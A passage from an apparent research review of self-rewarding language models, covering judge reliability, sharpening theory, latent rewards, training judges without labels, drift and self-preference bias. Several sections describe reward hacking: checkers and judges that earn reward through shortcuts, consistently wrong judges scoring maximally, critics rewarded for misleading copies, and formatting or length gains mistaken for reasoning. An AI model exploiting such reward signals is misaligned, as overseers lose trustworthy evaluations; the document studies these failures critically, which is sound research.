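With 50 samples, at least one was almost always correct, which suggests that a better self-reward could achieve more. This is weaker evidence for the four of the six tasks that have multiple-choice or true-or-false answers, because 50 guesses will usually include the right one.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models on their own most likely answers, choosing combinations of model and task that had looked promising. Compared with greedy decoding before training, the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini rose by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics. Mistral-7B gained 9% on competition mathematics, with a margin of error of more than 5 points. These results come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which makes the method look better than it is. The results still show that a model can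 learn to give in one attempt answers that it used to find by sampling 50 times.

Huang and colleagues' theory allows any self-reward, but their guarantees are for log-probability. They did not test having a model judge its answers in writing, so their work does not show how much such judgments can add.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this directly. They separate the quality of a model's verdicts from the effects of training on them. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that model f writes, for example the share that are correct. A model g, which may be the same one, judges the answers, and a weight function w turns its scores û_g into weights. The simplest weight function keeps answers above a threshold and drops the rest. The generation-verification gap is

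gap(f, g) = J( f[w(û_g)] ) − J(f)

where f[w(û_g)] stands for the reweighted answers. When answers are simply right or wrong and the filter keeps or drops them, this is essentially the gain from checking in Lu and colleagues' study. Training the model on the surviving answers should raise its accuracy by about the size of the gap, less whatever it fails to learn from them.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap above one percentage point, so the researchers also define a relative gap. For each prompt, they divide the gain by the distance to a perfect score, then average over prompts. If filtering raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 70% on every prompt, the relative gap is 10/40, or 25%.

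For each question, they sampled 128 answers and one verdict per answer. They used base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, without chat training, and compared several ways of obtaining a verdict. In the multiple-choice version, the score is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct" as opposed to "Incorrect". In the written version, the model reasons first, then gives either a mark out of ten or a pass or fail. A third method runs a knockout tournament between answers.

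With nearly every method, the smallest models had no positive gap on school and competition mathematics, even though they solved some of the problems. These models included Llama 2 7B and two Qwen models with half a billion parameters. With written marks out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily, roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

The growth with scale appears to conflict with the finding of Lu and colleagues that stronger solvers were no better at improving their own work. This could be because Lu and colleagues measured absolute gains and included models with extensive training after pretraining. When Song and colleagues repeated some of their tests on chat models, the results became noisier. Song and colleagues also varied the size of the judge and the writer separately. The gap grew with a larger judge and shrank with a larger writer,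 since a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot. Both effects apply when a larger model judges its own answers.

Large gaps do not simply appear wherever checking is easier in principle. The researchers tested this with 288 small sudoku puzzles on a four-by-four grid and with Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google:

| Qwen2 model | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Factual accuracy | Factual gap |
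|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.62% | 0.04 | 13.87% | 0.04 |
| 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 | 29.09% | 0.79 |
| 72B | 8.82% | 16.99 | 41.45% | 0.28 |

For sudoku, filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but did not help the others. Checking a completed grid takes several steps of reasoning, even though it is easy for a person, and Song and colleagues suspect that models see far fewer checked sudokus than checked sums in pretraining. For factual questions, the gap stayed below one point at every size. The researchers had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact can neither state it nor check it.

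Different ways of asking for a verdict also brought out different knowledge. The multiple-choice and written verdicts were only weakly correlated, and answers that passed several checks were more often correct. For the 72B model, the gap was 2.51 points with the best single method and 3.65 with all three combined.

Song and colleagues then ran the full loop on four Qwen1.5 models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems and written pass-or-fail verdicts. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. With multiple-choice verdicts, it disappeared after one round. A gap of zero means that the filter no longer improves the mix of answers, either because few errors remain or because the judge accepts the ones that do.

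After the first round, the 7B and 14B models did better than the researchers had predicted from their gaps. The researchers traced the excess to formatting. The models had learned to put the final answer where the scoring script could read it, and the excess disappeared when the researchers used a script that accepted the answer anywhere. If a paper reports only scores before and after training, readers can mistake this kind of gain for better reasoning.

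The loop also made the answers less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The models became more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but even with many attempts they no longer solved some problems they used to solve occasionally. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge could not recognise rare correct answers, so training gradually removed them.

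### Recognising a fact before being able to state it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) reached a different result for factual knowledge. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They fine-tuned eight open models on the sentences and tested them after each pass through the data. In one test, the models had to name the cure. In the others, they had to judge whether a proposed cure, either Hoibalbali or a wrong candidate, was correct.

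All the models learned to verify the invented facts before they could state them. For a time, a model judged candidate answers well above chance but produced almost no right answers. With more exposure, most models' ability to state the facts caught up with their ability to verify them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined slowly and then levelled off.

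OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern on real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When offered a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. It could both recall and verify the scores of more recent games, which presumably have more coverage online. Longer reasoning barely changed either ability. Smaller models distilled from the large ones had wider gaps between recall and verification, so on facts the gap does not simply grow with scale.

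How often a model has seen a fact partly explains the conflict with Song and colleagues. A gap appears only for facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but too seldom to recall, and an average over common trivia may include few of these. The source of the candidate answers also matters. Davidson and colleagues, who did not test self-training, supplied the wrong answers themselves. In self-training, wrong answers come from the model, which may accept a half-remembered wrong score for the same reason that it wrote it.

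Coverage would still limit what a loop could do with such hidden knowledge. While a model can recognise "Hoibalbali" but never writes it, its samples contain no correct answer for the judge to select, so the loop can't use that knowledge.

The researchers also changed a fact and trained the models on the new version. The models then stated the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct, so as judges they would give full marks to outdated answers.

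### Repeated rounds and the model's own favourite

Huang and colleagues analyse a single round of training. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, claim the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding. They also use log-probability as the reward, but they update it each round, so that the model from round t supplies the reward for the next:

r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x)

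Take a question with three possible answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, the ideal update squares each probability and divides by the sum of the squares. The first round gives 0.25/0.38, 0.09/0.38 and 0.04/0.38:

| | A | B | C | 1 / probability of the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| After one round | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.52 |
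| After two rounds | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.16 |
| After three rounds | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.02 |

The calculation is the same whichever answer is right. Two rounds raise the model's accuracy on this question from 50% to 87% if A is right, and lower it from 30% to 11% if B is right. Squaring never changes the order of the answers. Updating the reward only speeds up the process. If the reward stayed fixed at the starting model's log-probabilities, A's probability would reach 78% after two rounds instead of 87%.

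Over many questions, this can still improve accuracy. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for 100 questions and is well calibrated, so that A is right for 50 of them, B for 30 and C for 20. A sampled answer is right 38% of the time at the start and 47% of the time after two rounds, and further rounds bring this closer to 50%. Over the same two rounds, the chance that ten samples include the right answer falls from 97% to 75%. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern in pass@k, and here it follows from arithmetic alone. If the model were badly calibrated, with A right for only 20 questions and B for 60, two rounds would lower its accuracy from 32% to 24%.

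The last column of the table, averaged over prompts, is what Fu and colleagues call the policy condition number, κ (kappa). It is the coverage coefficient under another name, computed afresh for each model in the series. A high κ means that the model spreads its probability over many answers. The researchers first prove a lower bound for a single round. In some hard cases, whatever the algorithm, the share of prompts on which it fails is at least about

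√( κ₀ · log|Π| / n )

where κ₀ belongs to the starting model and n is the number of training examples. If κ₀ is about as large as n, the failure rate doesn't shrink towards zero, and a single round can't be relied on.

For T rounds, they prove that the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

( 1 / (γδ√n) ) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

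Here γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, and c is the lowest probability that any model in the series gives its favourite on any prompt. The starting model appears only in the second term in the brackets, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model. In their account, the early rounds make the model consistent with itself, and it then learns efficiently from the data in later rounds.

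The formula supports this conclusion less than it seems to. The series includes the starting model, so c can't be higher than the lowest probability that model gives a favourite. Every number averaged in κ₀ is therefore at most 1/c, and so is κ₀. The second term is then no larger than the first even when T is 1, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The paper also estimates the number of rounds needed to make the starting model's influence negligible as log(cκ₀) / log(1 + √(nc)), up to a constant factor. Since cκ₀ is at most 1, this estimate is never above zero.

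The theorem's definition of success is also narrow. Fu and colleagues require only that the final model be confident in its own favourite answer, whereas Huang and colleagues require the trained model to give the original model's favourite. A model that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question with complete certainty would meet Fu and colleagues' requirement. They write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". In the worked example, repetition removes the model's initial uncertainty, but its initial preference for A determines the outcome.

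The theorem therefore explains less about Yuan and colleagues' experiment than its title suggests. Fu and colleagues point out that the gains in such experiments come early and then level off, as their formula predicts, but a judge that stops being informative would produce the same curve. The rewards also differ. A log-probability reward is never higher for an answer to which the model assigns a lower probability. In the wine-stain example, the reference model gave the bad advice twice the probability of the good advice, so scrubbing with hot water would get the higher log-probability reward. A written verdict comes from a separate prompt and may favour blotting with cold water, in which case DPO reverses their order. Written verdicts can therefore correct the actor's preferences or introduce new errors, and the guarantees cover neither case.

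### A reward model inside the language model

Related work gives a reason to trust log-probability as a measure of quality. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model. Their proof uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain an expert's recorded choices. In their version, the expert makes better choices more often but doesn't always make the best one.

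Before a language model computes the probabilities for the next token, it computes a raw score for each one, called a logit. Li and colleagues show that ordinary training gives these logits the role that reinforcement learning assigns to Q-values, which measure how much total reward to expect after a given action. *LC-ERD* (2026), a later paper on mathematical and logical reasoning, relies on the same identity. Write Q(s, a) for the logit of token a after text s, V(s) for the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over all tokens, and s′ for the text with the new token added. The reward for the token is then

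Q(s, a) − V(s′) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

because the log-probability of a token is its logit minus V(s). Over a whole answer, each V(s′) cancels with the V(s) of the next step. If V is zero at the end of the answer, the total is

r(x, y) = log π(y | x) + V(x)

V(x) cancels in comparisons between answers to the same prompt, as Z(x) does in DPO. For these comparisons, the latent reward is the same log-probability that Huang and colleagues use.

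Li and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning with this reward improves the model's error bound. The base model's bound grows with the square of the answer's length, because one wrong token can lead to others, while the bound after training grows only in proportion to the length. They report that the latent reward outperformed prompted verdicts in their experiments and could surpass reward models trained for the purpose.

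All this assumes that the training text is the work of an expert. The more probable answer is usually the better one when correct statements outnumber errors, but the same derivation gives a misconception the higher reward when it is more common than the truth. *LC-ERD* describes the latent reward as capturing the "logical consistency of the data", but a popular myth can also be consistent.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies the idea to supervised fine-tuning, where it is easier to defend the assumption that the demonstrations come from an expert, since developers choose them. It recovers a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model, measured against a baseline, and uses that reward for a further step of reinforcement learning. This step therefore draws on information that people put into the demonstrations.

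Extracting the latent reward again after a round of training yields no new preferences. With β = 1 and an exact update, training doubles each answer's log-probability, apart from a constant shared by all answers to a prompt. The second reward therefore ranks the answers as the first did, but the differences between their rewards are twice as large.

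## Whether judging can be improved without labelled answers

The sharpening results describe what a loop can gain from its existing judge. To go further, it needs a better judge, and researchers differ on how to get one. Yuan and colleagues expect the judge to improve along with the actor, while Wu and colleagues train it with a meta-judge. But if the judge is unreliable enough to need a meta-judge, then the meta-judge needs a judge too, and so on. Every level runs on the same weights and is prone to the same errors, unlike an appeal court, where different people hear the case. Wu and colleagues' meta-judge was more biased after a single round.

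To escape this regress, a training signal must be one that would change if the facts were different. An answer key meets this condition, because its entry for 1900 would be different if every fourth year really were a leap year. A model that wrongly believes every fourth year is a leap year would give the same verdict on 1900 in either case, and so would a copy of the model asked to review that verdict. If a reward depends only on what the model believes, a consistently wrong judge can receive as much reward as a correct one.

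### Pairs whose order follows from how they were made

Developers can know which of two answers is better without asking a judge if they deliberately produce a worse one. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), a model answers a user's prompt, then writes a related prompt with a different meaning and answers that one too. If the user wanted a note asking the landlord to fix a dripping tap, the altered prompt might ask for a note thanking the landlord for fixing it. The second note may be just as polite and fluent, but it is a worse answer to the original prompt because it doesn't ask for the repair.

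The judge compares the two answers 15 times. A script discards the verdicts that pick the wrong answer, then adds one of the others, with its reasoning, to the training data. If all 15 are wrong, the pair drops out. The researchers started with 20,582 prompts and ran five rounds, each time fine-tuning the original Llama 3 70B Instruct on verdicts from the latest judge. They tested the judges on RewardBench, a standard set of about 3,000 answer pairs with known preferences, and on two sets of human judgments:

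| Agreement with the labels | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 75.4% | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| RewardBench, harder chat | 58.9% | 69.0% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.2% | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 78.5% | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| HelpSteer2, human ratings | 65.5% | 68.4% | 71.0% |
| MT-Bench, human preferences | 77.8% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

Constructed pairs did about as well as human labels. Llama 3 scored 87.7% on RewardBench after four rounds on constructed pairs and 87.0% after four rounds on human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2. Another model, Mixtral, wrote the constructed pairs and the verdicts for the first round, which brought two-thirds of the total gain. Using Mixtral seems not to have mattered much, because one round with data from Llama 3 itself reached 83.5%.

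The gains are uneven, however. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by only about a point. All the training prompts came from the reasoning category, yet reasoning improved far less than harder chat or safety. A likely explanation is that an altered question tests whether an answer fits the question, not whether it is true. Suppose the prompt asks whether 1900 was a leap year and the altered prompt asks about 1896. A model that applies the false rule that every fourth year is a leap year answers yes to both. The constructed order ranks the answer about 1900 higher, so the script keeps a verdict that picks it and praises its reasoning, and the judge trains on the false rule.

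The method doesn't reward a judge for consistently preferring fluent answers that address the wrong question, so it escapes the regress for this kind of error. However, it cannot correct the judge on a pair where all 15 verdicts are wrong, because it discards that pair. Wang and colleagues also assume that the original model can already evaluate answers reasonably well and broadly shares human preferences.

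*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the filtering with reinforcement learning. The judge reasons about a pair of answers, picks one and receives a reward of 1 if it picked the answer known to be better. Of the 22,000 training pairs, 17,000 came from altered prompts. The other 5,000 were pairs of answers to mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. In these pairs the rejected answer disagreed with an answer key, so this part of the training did use labels.

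The labels seem to have made a difference. On test pairs with a known correct answer, the 70B judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 86.0% on MATH problems and by 5 to 7 points in four other areas. On 10,200 pairs ranked by people, it rose only from 65.9% to 66.3%. There may be little room for improvement on this test, since the much larger DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68.0%. The 8B judge started lower and gained 3.9 points, to 60.3%.

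Developers can also get ranked pairs of answers without deliberately making one worse. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that pairs a model's current answers with its earlier ones. It rewards a generator of grading criteria when they lead a frozen judge to rank the pair correctly, which appears to mean putting the newer answer first. Models trained with these criteria averaged 69.5 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7 for models trained with criteria from GPT-4.1. But this ranking is correct only if training has improved the answers. If training has only made them more flattering, the generator will learn to write criteria that favour flattery.

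### Critiques that have to help

In *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, a critique counts as good if it helps improve an answer. Four copies of one model each answer a prompt, rank and criticise one another's answers, and revise their own. A critic's reward depends on how much the criticised answer's score changes after revision. The reward is higher if the score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 than if it stays at 0.4.

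This is easier for the model than meta-judging. For example, three copies might recommend a common painkiller without mentioning that it can harm people with kidney disease. If a fourth copy adds the warning, the other three may correctly judge the revised advice to be better, even though their own answers left the warning out. Comparing two verdicts in the abstract might not have brought out their knowledge of the risk.

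But the scores come only from consensus among the copies. If they have all learned the false leap-year rule, a critic can persuade one of them to change a correct answer about 1900 to a wrong one. The others then rank the revision higher, and the critic is rewarded. The regress remains because the copies must now judge whether a revision is better instead of whether a critique is right, and they use the same weights for both judgments. Scoring the revisions with a test suite or an answer key would end the regress, but the method would then need an outside signal.

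The reward also trains only part of what a judge does. It teaches the model to find faults that others will act on, but it doesn't reward the model for correctly saying that an answer needs no changes, because that critique cannot improve the answer.

In the January 2026 version of *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, the trained models scored 2.7 to 8.3 points higher than self-rewarding baselines on five benchmarks and came close to models trained with correct answers. These results suggest that consensus was a good guide on those tasks. They are weaker evidence that the models became better judges, because the same training also taught them to write and revise answers.

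### Verdicts that have to agree with one another

Ou and colleagues reward the judge for being consistent. In their method, SERL, the model writes four answers to a prompt and compares each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. The answers' win rates give an overall ranking. A verdict earns 1 if its preferred answer ranks above the other, −1 if below, and 0 if the two tie.

Take three answers, of which A is the best and C the worst, and three judges that compare each pair once:

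| Judge | Verdicts | Wins for A, B, C | Reward for each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right every time | A over B, A over C, B over C | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Wrong every time | B over A, C over A, C over B | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Goes in a circle | A over B, B over C, C over A | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

A judge that gets every comparison wrong gets the maximum score, apart from a small adjustment that SERL makes for answer length. Reversing every verdict also reverses the ranking, so each verdict agrees with the new ranking exactly as it did with the old one.

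The reward can still help a judge whose errors are mostly random. If the model picks the better of two answers in three out of four comparisons, its wrong verdicts usually conflict with the ranking, and training makes them rarer. But if it picks the worse answer in three out of four, training makes its correct verdicts rarer.

When Ou and colleagues stopped swapping the order of the answers, the judge came to prefer whichever answer it read second. If the four answers always appear in the same order, such a judge can produce a consistent ranking without reading any of them. With the swap, each answer wins half of its comparisons, so all four tie and the verdicts receive no reward. The swap works because the researchers knew about position bias and could cancel it, but changing the order would not remove a preference for confident wording.

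The tests of the method measure the quality of the model's answers, as graded by GPT models. GPT-4o preferred the full method's answers to those from a version without the judge's reward, with win rates of 54.7% for summaries and 55.3% for stories. But training only the judge left the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval at 51.5%, slightly below where it started.

In a related experiment, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026, *RecurSE*) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge to agree with the majority of its own verdicts. Its accuracy on 100 prompts with human-verified labels rose from 60.8% to 65.3%, then fell to 56.5%, below where it had started. This was a control experiment with a simpler reward than SERL's, which also uses comparisons between different pairs of answers, but it confirms that a judge can learn to agree with itself while becoming less accurate.

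### A checker that reads the judge's reasoning

In Liu and colleagues' own method, the judge receives a prompt, an answer and a list of criteria, such as whether a reply to a patient asks for missing details. The judge writes eight evaluations of each answer, and in each one it explains its reasoning and gives a YES or NO for every criterion. The checker, a copy of the same model, acts much like a meta-judge. It scores each evaluation from 0 to 4 for the accuracy of the verdicts and the clarity of the explanation. Training makes the judge more likely to produce evaluations with above-average scores, and the checker receives the judge's new weights after every step.

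Liu and colleagues first had the checker answer YES or NO, as the judge did, to whether the judge had been right on each criterion. This created a shortcut. Because the checker was a copy of the judge, training that made the judge more likely to write YES had the same effect on the checker, which then approved more verdicts. Between steps 10 and 100, the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 73%. When the checker instead gave a score from 0 to 4, the reward rose from 0.48 to 0.66 and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%. The new format removed this shortcut, but the researchers don't claim that it removed all others.

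They then compared the judge with several sets of labels that played no part in the reward:

| Test of the 9B judge | Source of the labels | Untrained | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria, 100 prompts | Models, then verified by people | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All criteria, same prompts | A panel of models | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench | Majority of physicians | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
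| Summaries (correlation) | Human ratings | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

This is the most direct evidence that a judge can improve without labels in its reward. A Gemma model and a 27B Qwen model also improved on the hard criteria, by 5.2 and 3.9 points. Using the improved 9B judge's verdicts as preference pairs for DPO training raised the 27B model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 80.9% to 81.5%. With the untrained judge's verdicts, the score fell to 79.0%.

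It is less clear why the method works. Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge and checker have to improve together. With a checker frozen at the original weights, the judge's accuracy on the hard criteria peaked at only 62.7%. But with a fixed 27B checker it reached 73.1%, almost as high as with shared weights. The fixed 27B checker also led to better results than shared weights on the summaries and on a test of preferences between answers, though worse results on HealthBench.

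The table also shows that the judge kept improving on the hard criteria while getting worse on the other tests. Liu and colleagues therefore choose when to stop with an index computed on the 100 human-verified prompts:

V = ( A + 2(1 − e) ) / 3

Here A is the judge's accuracy, and e is the average error in the checker's scores, divided by 4 so that it lies between 0 and 1. If the judge is right about half the criteria, the checker should give 2, so a score of 3 counts as an error of 0.25. The error has double weight because training depends on the difference between two scores, and both can be wrong. The index was highest at step 130. Choosing by accuracy alone would have meant using step 180, where the judge beat the untrained version on only two of four outside tests. For the Gemma model, both rules led to the same step.

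The index is a doubtful measure of whether the checker can tell good evaluations from bad ones. At step 130, the checker gave exactly the right score 48.2% of the time. Always giving a 4 would have been right about 53.6% of the time, because that is how often the judge got all the criteria for a prompt right. At step 200, the checker was right 36.0% of the time, while always giving a 4 would have been right 61.0% of the time. Some of the checker's errors were unreadable outputs, and it must have ranked evaluations well enough for the judge to learn. But part of its apparent progress up to step 130 came from the judge getting all the criteria right more often.

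A judge that is consistently wrong can earn high scores here too, because a checker with the same error will probably rate its reasoning as accurate and clear. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a checker with systematic biases could reward flawed reasoning. The researchers use the human-verified prompts only to choose which version of the judge to keep. These prompts can reveal a general decline in the judge, but they can't correct an error the model had from the start, and they can reveal such an error only if it bears on one of their roughly 250 criteria.

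### Where the regress ends

Of these designs, only constructed pairs avoid the regress, and only for faults that developers know how to introduce. For example, developers know that an answer to a different question is worse, however the judge scores it. They could also construct pairs in which one answer omits a step or breaks a formatting rule. Pairs that expose a model's misconception are much harder to construct, because the model will probably repeat the misconception in both answers.

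Consensus, consistency and a shared-weight checker all rely on another judgment by the same model, which itself needs checking. They can still help when the new judgment is easier or its errors are mostly random. RecurSE brings in outside facts through human-verified prompts, but uses them only to decide when to stop training.

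## How self-judgments change over repeated rounds

RecurSE needed a stopping rule because its judge kept improving on one test while getting worse on others. Similarly, in loops that label preference pairs using written verdicts or implicit rewards, gains often shrink within a few rounds and sometimes turn into losses.

One possible cause is saturation, in which the judge no longer separates better answers from worse, so further rounds bring no gain. Another is drift, in which the judge's standard moves away from the quality it was meant to measure. For example, a saturated judge might score four drafts of a complaint to an airline 4.9, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.8, where the small differences would be mostly noise. A judge that has drifted might score them 5, 4, 2 and 1, with the longest draft scoring highest and the shortest lowest.

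Researchers can detect saturation by tracking the spread of the judge's scores and the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers. An outside grader should measure the difference in quality, because a judge can give very different scores to equally good answers. To detect drift, researchers can test the judge after every round on the same pairs with known preferences, such as those in RewardBench. Pairs written by the current model are unsuitable because they get harder to tell apart as the model improves, so agreement on them can fall even if the judge's standard hasn't changed.

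An experiment in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* illustrates how scores for the answers alone can be misleading. Over three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, Mistral-7B-Instruct's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. Its length-controlled win rate peaked at 26.7% after the first round and fell to 24.0% by the third, while its average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The judge may have drifted, but a constant preference for long answers could have had the same effect. The paper's test on RewardBench is better evidence of drift. Among the pairs on which the model's written verdict and its implicit reward agreed, the share it judged correctly fell gradually from round to round. But the two signals may have agreed on different pairs each time, so this isn't a clean measurement either.

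### Why the training signal fades

As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that this weakens DPO. For one pair, the change that DPO makes to the weights is proportional to

β · (1 − σ(m)) · ( ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) )

Here m is the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change to the weights that would raise the probability of answer y fastest. The factor 1 − σ(m) starts every round at one half, because the model begins the round identical to its reference, but the expression in the last brackets shrinks over the rounds. If the chosen answer to the wine-stain question is "blot it with cold water" and the rejected one is "dab it with cold water", almost any change that makes one more probable also makes the other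 more probable, so the two terms nearly cancel.

The researchers prove that the size of this last expression is at most K · ‖h_w − h_l‖, where h_w and h_l are the model's internal representations of the two answers and K is a finite number. Because K depends on the pair of answers, the bound doesn't determine how similar two answers can get before the signal becomes too weak to be useful.

The researchers measured four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B. The representations of chosen and rejected answers became more alike, and the difference in quality between them, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its initial size. An outside measurement like this is needed when a model's own scores saturate. The model's length-controlled win rate still rose in every round, from 8.7% to 19.9%, although its Arena-Hard score peaked in the third, so the researchers' claim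 that these changes make training collapse goes too far.

### Confident labels for near-ties

When two answers are about equally good, DPO still requires one to be marked chosen and the other rejected, and the loss treats that label as certain. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, blame these overconfident labels for much of the decline in self-rewarding loops. When written scores tie, the prompt is dropped. Implicit rewards are continuous and practically never tie, so every prompt yields a pair, however small the difference.

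To see how stable such labels are, the CREAM researchers ranked five answers per prompt by the implicit rewards of two successive models. The two models agreed on both the best and the worst answer for only 3% of prompts after one round of ordinary self-rewarding, and for 12% after the second. Two random rankings would agree on 5%. So most best-worst pairs would have been different if the researchers had labelled them one round earlier or later.

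Labels can be unstable without causing drift. If they flip at random, their effects largely cancel out and the training is mostly wasted. They do more harm when a feature other than quality decides the near-ties, because the model then learns to write answers with more of that feature and rewards it again in the next round.

Length bias is the best documented, and implicit rewards are as prone to it as written verdicts. Chen and colleagues started from models trained on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs in which chosen and rejected answers have nearly the same average length. Yet in the first round of labelling by implicit reward, the chosen answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Position bias can arise only when a judge reads two texts side by side, as the meta-judge does. A bias towards the model's own style is harder to measure.

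### Does a model prefer its own answers?

Judges often favour their own answers over other models'. This could be because their answers are better, so researchers need an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold" judgments as a stand-in for true quality and defines the bias as the judge's score for its own answer minus the gold score.

A judge that votes for its own bad answer may not be biased. If it couldn't answer the question, it may not be able to recognise the better answer either, and may be guessing. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took comparisons that the judge's own answer should have lost and replaced that answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the judge's votes in the two versions as self-preference.

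They reran four earlier experiments with this control, and about half of the reported findings lost statistical significance. The following figures are for AlpacaEval prompts, where a majority of three outside models decided which answer was worse:

| Judge | Average vote for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
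| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest model chose almost at random, regardless of who had written the answer. The larger Qwen models voted for their own bad answers less often, but a larger share of those votes was specific to their own work. Differences in quality may still explain some of this, because the control matches answers only on having lost, and a strong model's losing answer is probably better than the average losing answer. Roytburg and colleagues also found only limited evidence that reasoning before the verdict reduces the bias, whereas earlier work without this control had found that it helps.

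In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than a panel of other judges did, even without knowing which model had written it. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. The paper therefore describes the effect as an affinity for a certain kind of output rather than a model recognising its own work.

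One explanation for such an affinity is familiarity. A model's own text has low perplexity for it, meaning that the model assigns the text a high probability, and a judge may score text higher for that reason. The evidence for this is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity. Among the outputs most familiar to the judge, the ratio that measures self-preference was 1.48 on a programming benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one, where 1 would mean no bias. Familiarity could therefore account for most of the self-preference on the medical benchmark, but clearly not on the programming one.

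*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in blind tests after controlling for quality and each judge's severity. Labels saying who had produced an item shifted the scores, even when the items were identical. The paper takes this as evidence against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference. But its judges evaluated selections that carried no trace of any model's style, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether judges prefer a familiar style.

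In a self-rewarding loop, the same model writes both answers, so a judge's preference for its own writing can't decide between them, but a preference for familiar text can. If the judge favours the more predictable answer, training will make the model's most typical phrasing even more typical. This is sharpening, whether or not the phrasing is good. The bias might also extend to models similar to the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, and each model in a loop closely resembles the one before. However, all of these studies tested fixed judges, so they don't show whether repeated self-training strengthens the preference.

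### Training less on doubtful labels

One remedy is to trust a label only if two of the model's own signals agree on it. In the self-consistency study, written verdicts and implicit rewards disagreed on about half of the pairs in every round. If their errors are independent, this can happen only when at least one of the two signals is no better than chance. The written verdicts are more likely to be that signal. When Mistral-7B, the weaker model, gave different scores to the two responses in a RewardBench pair, it scored the better response higher only about 50% of the time.

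The study's method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), labels each pair of answers during training instead of before it. At every step, the model computes two estimates of the probability that answer A is better than answer B. One comes from the implicit reward and the other from written-judge prompts, averaged over two wordings and both orders of the answers. If both estimates rank the same answer higher, the pair goes into the DPO loss. A second loss pulls the estimates towards each other and towards confident values. Each estimate serves as a target for the other only when it gives its higher-ranked answer a probability above 0.7.

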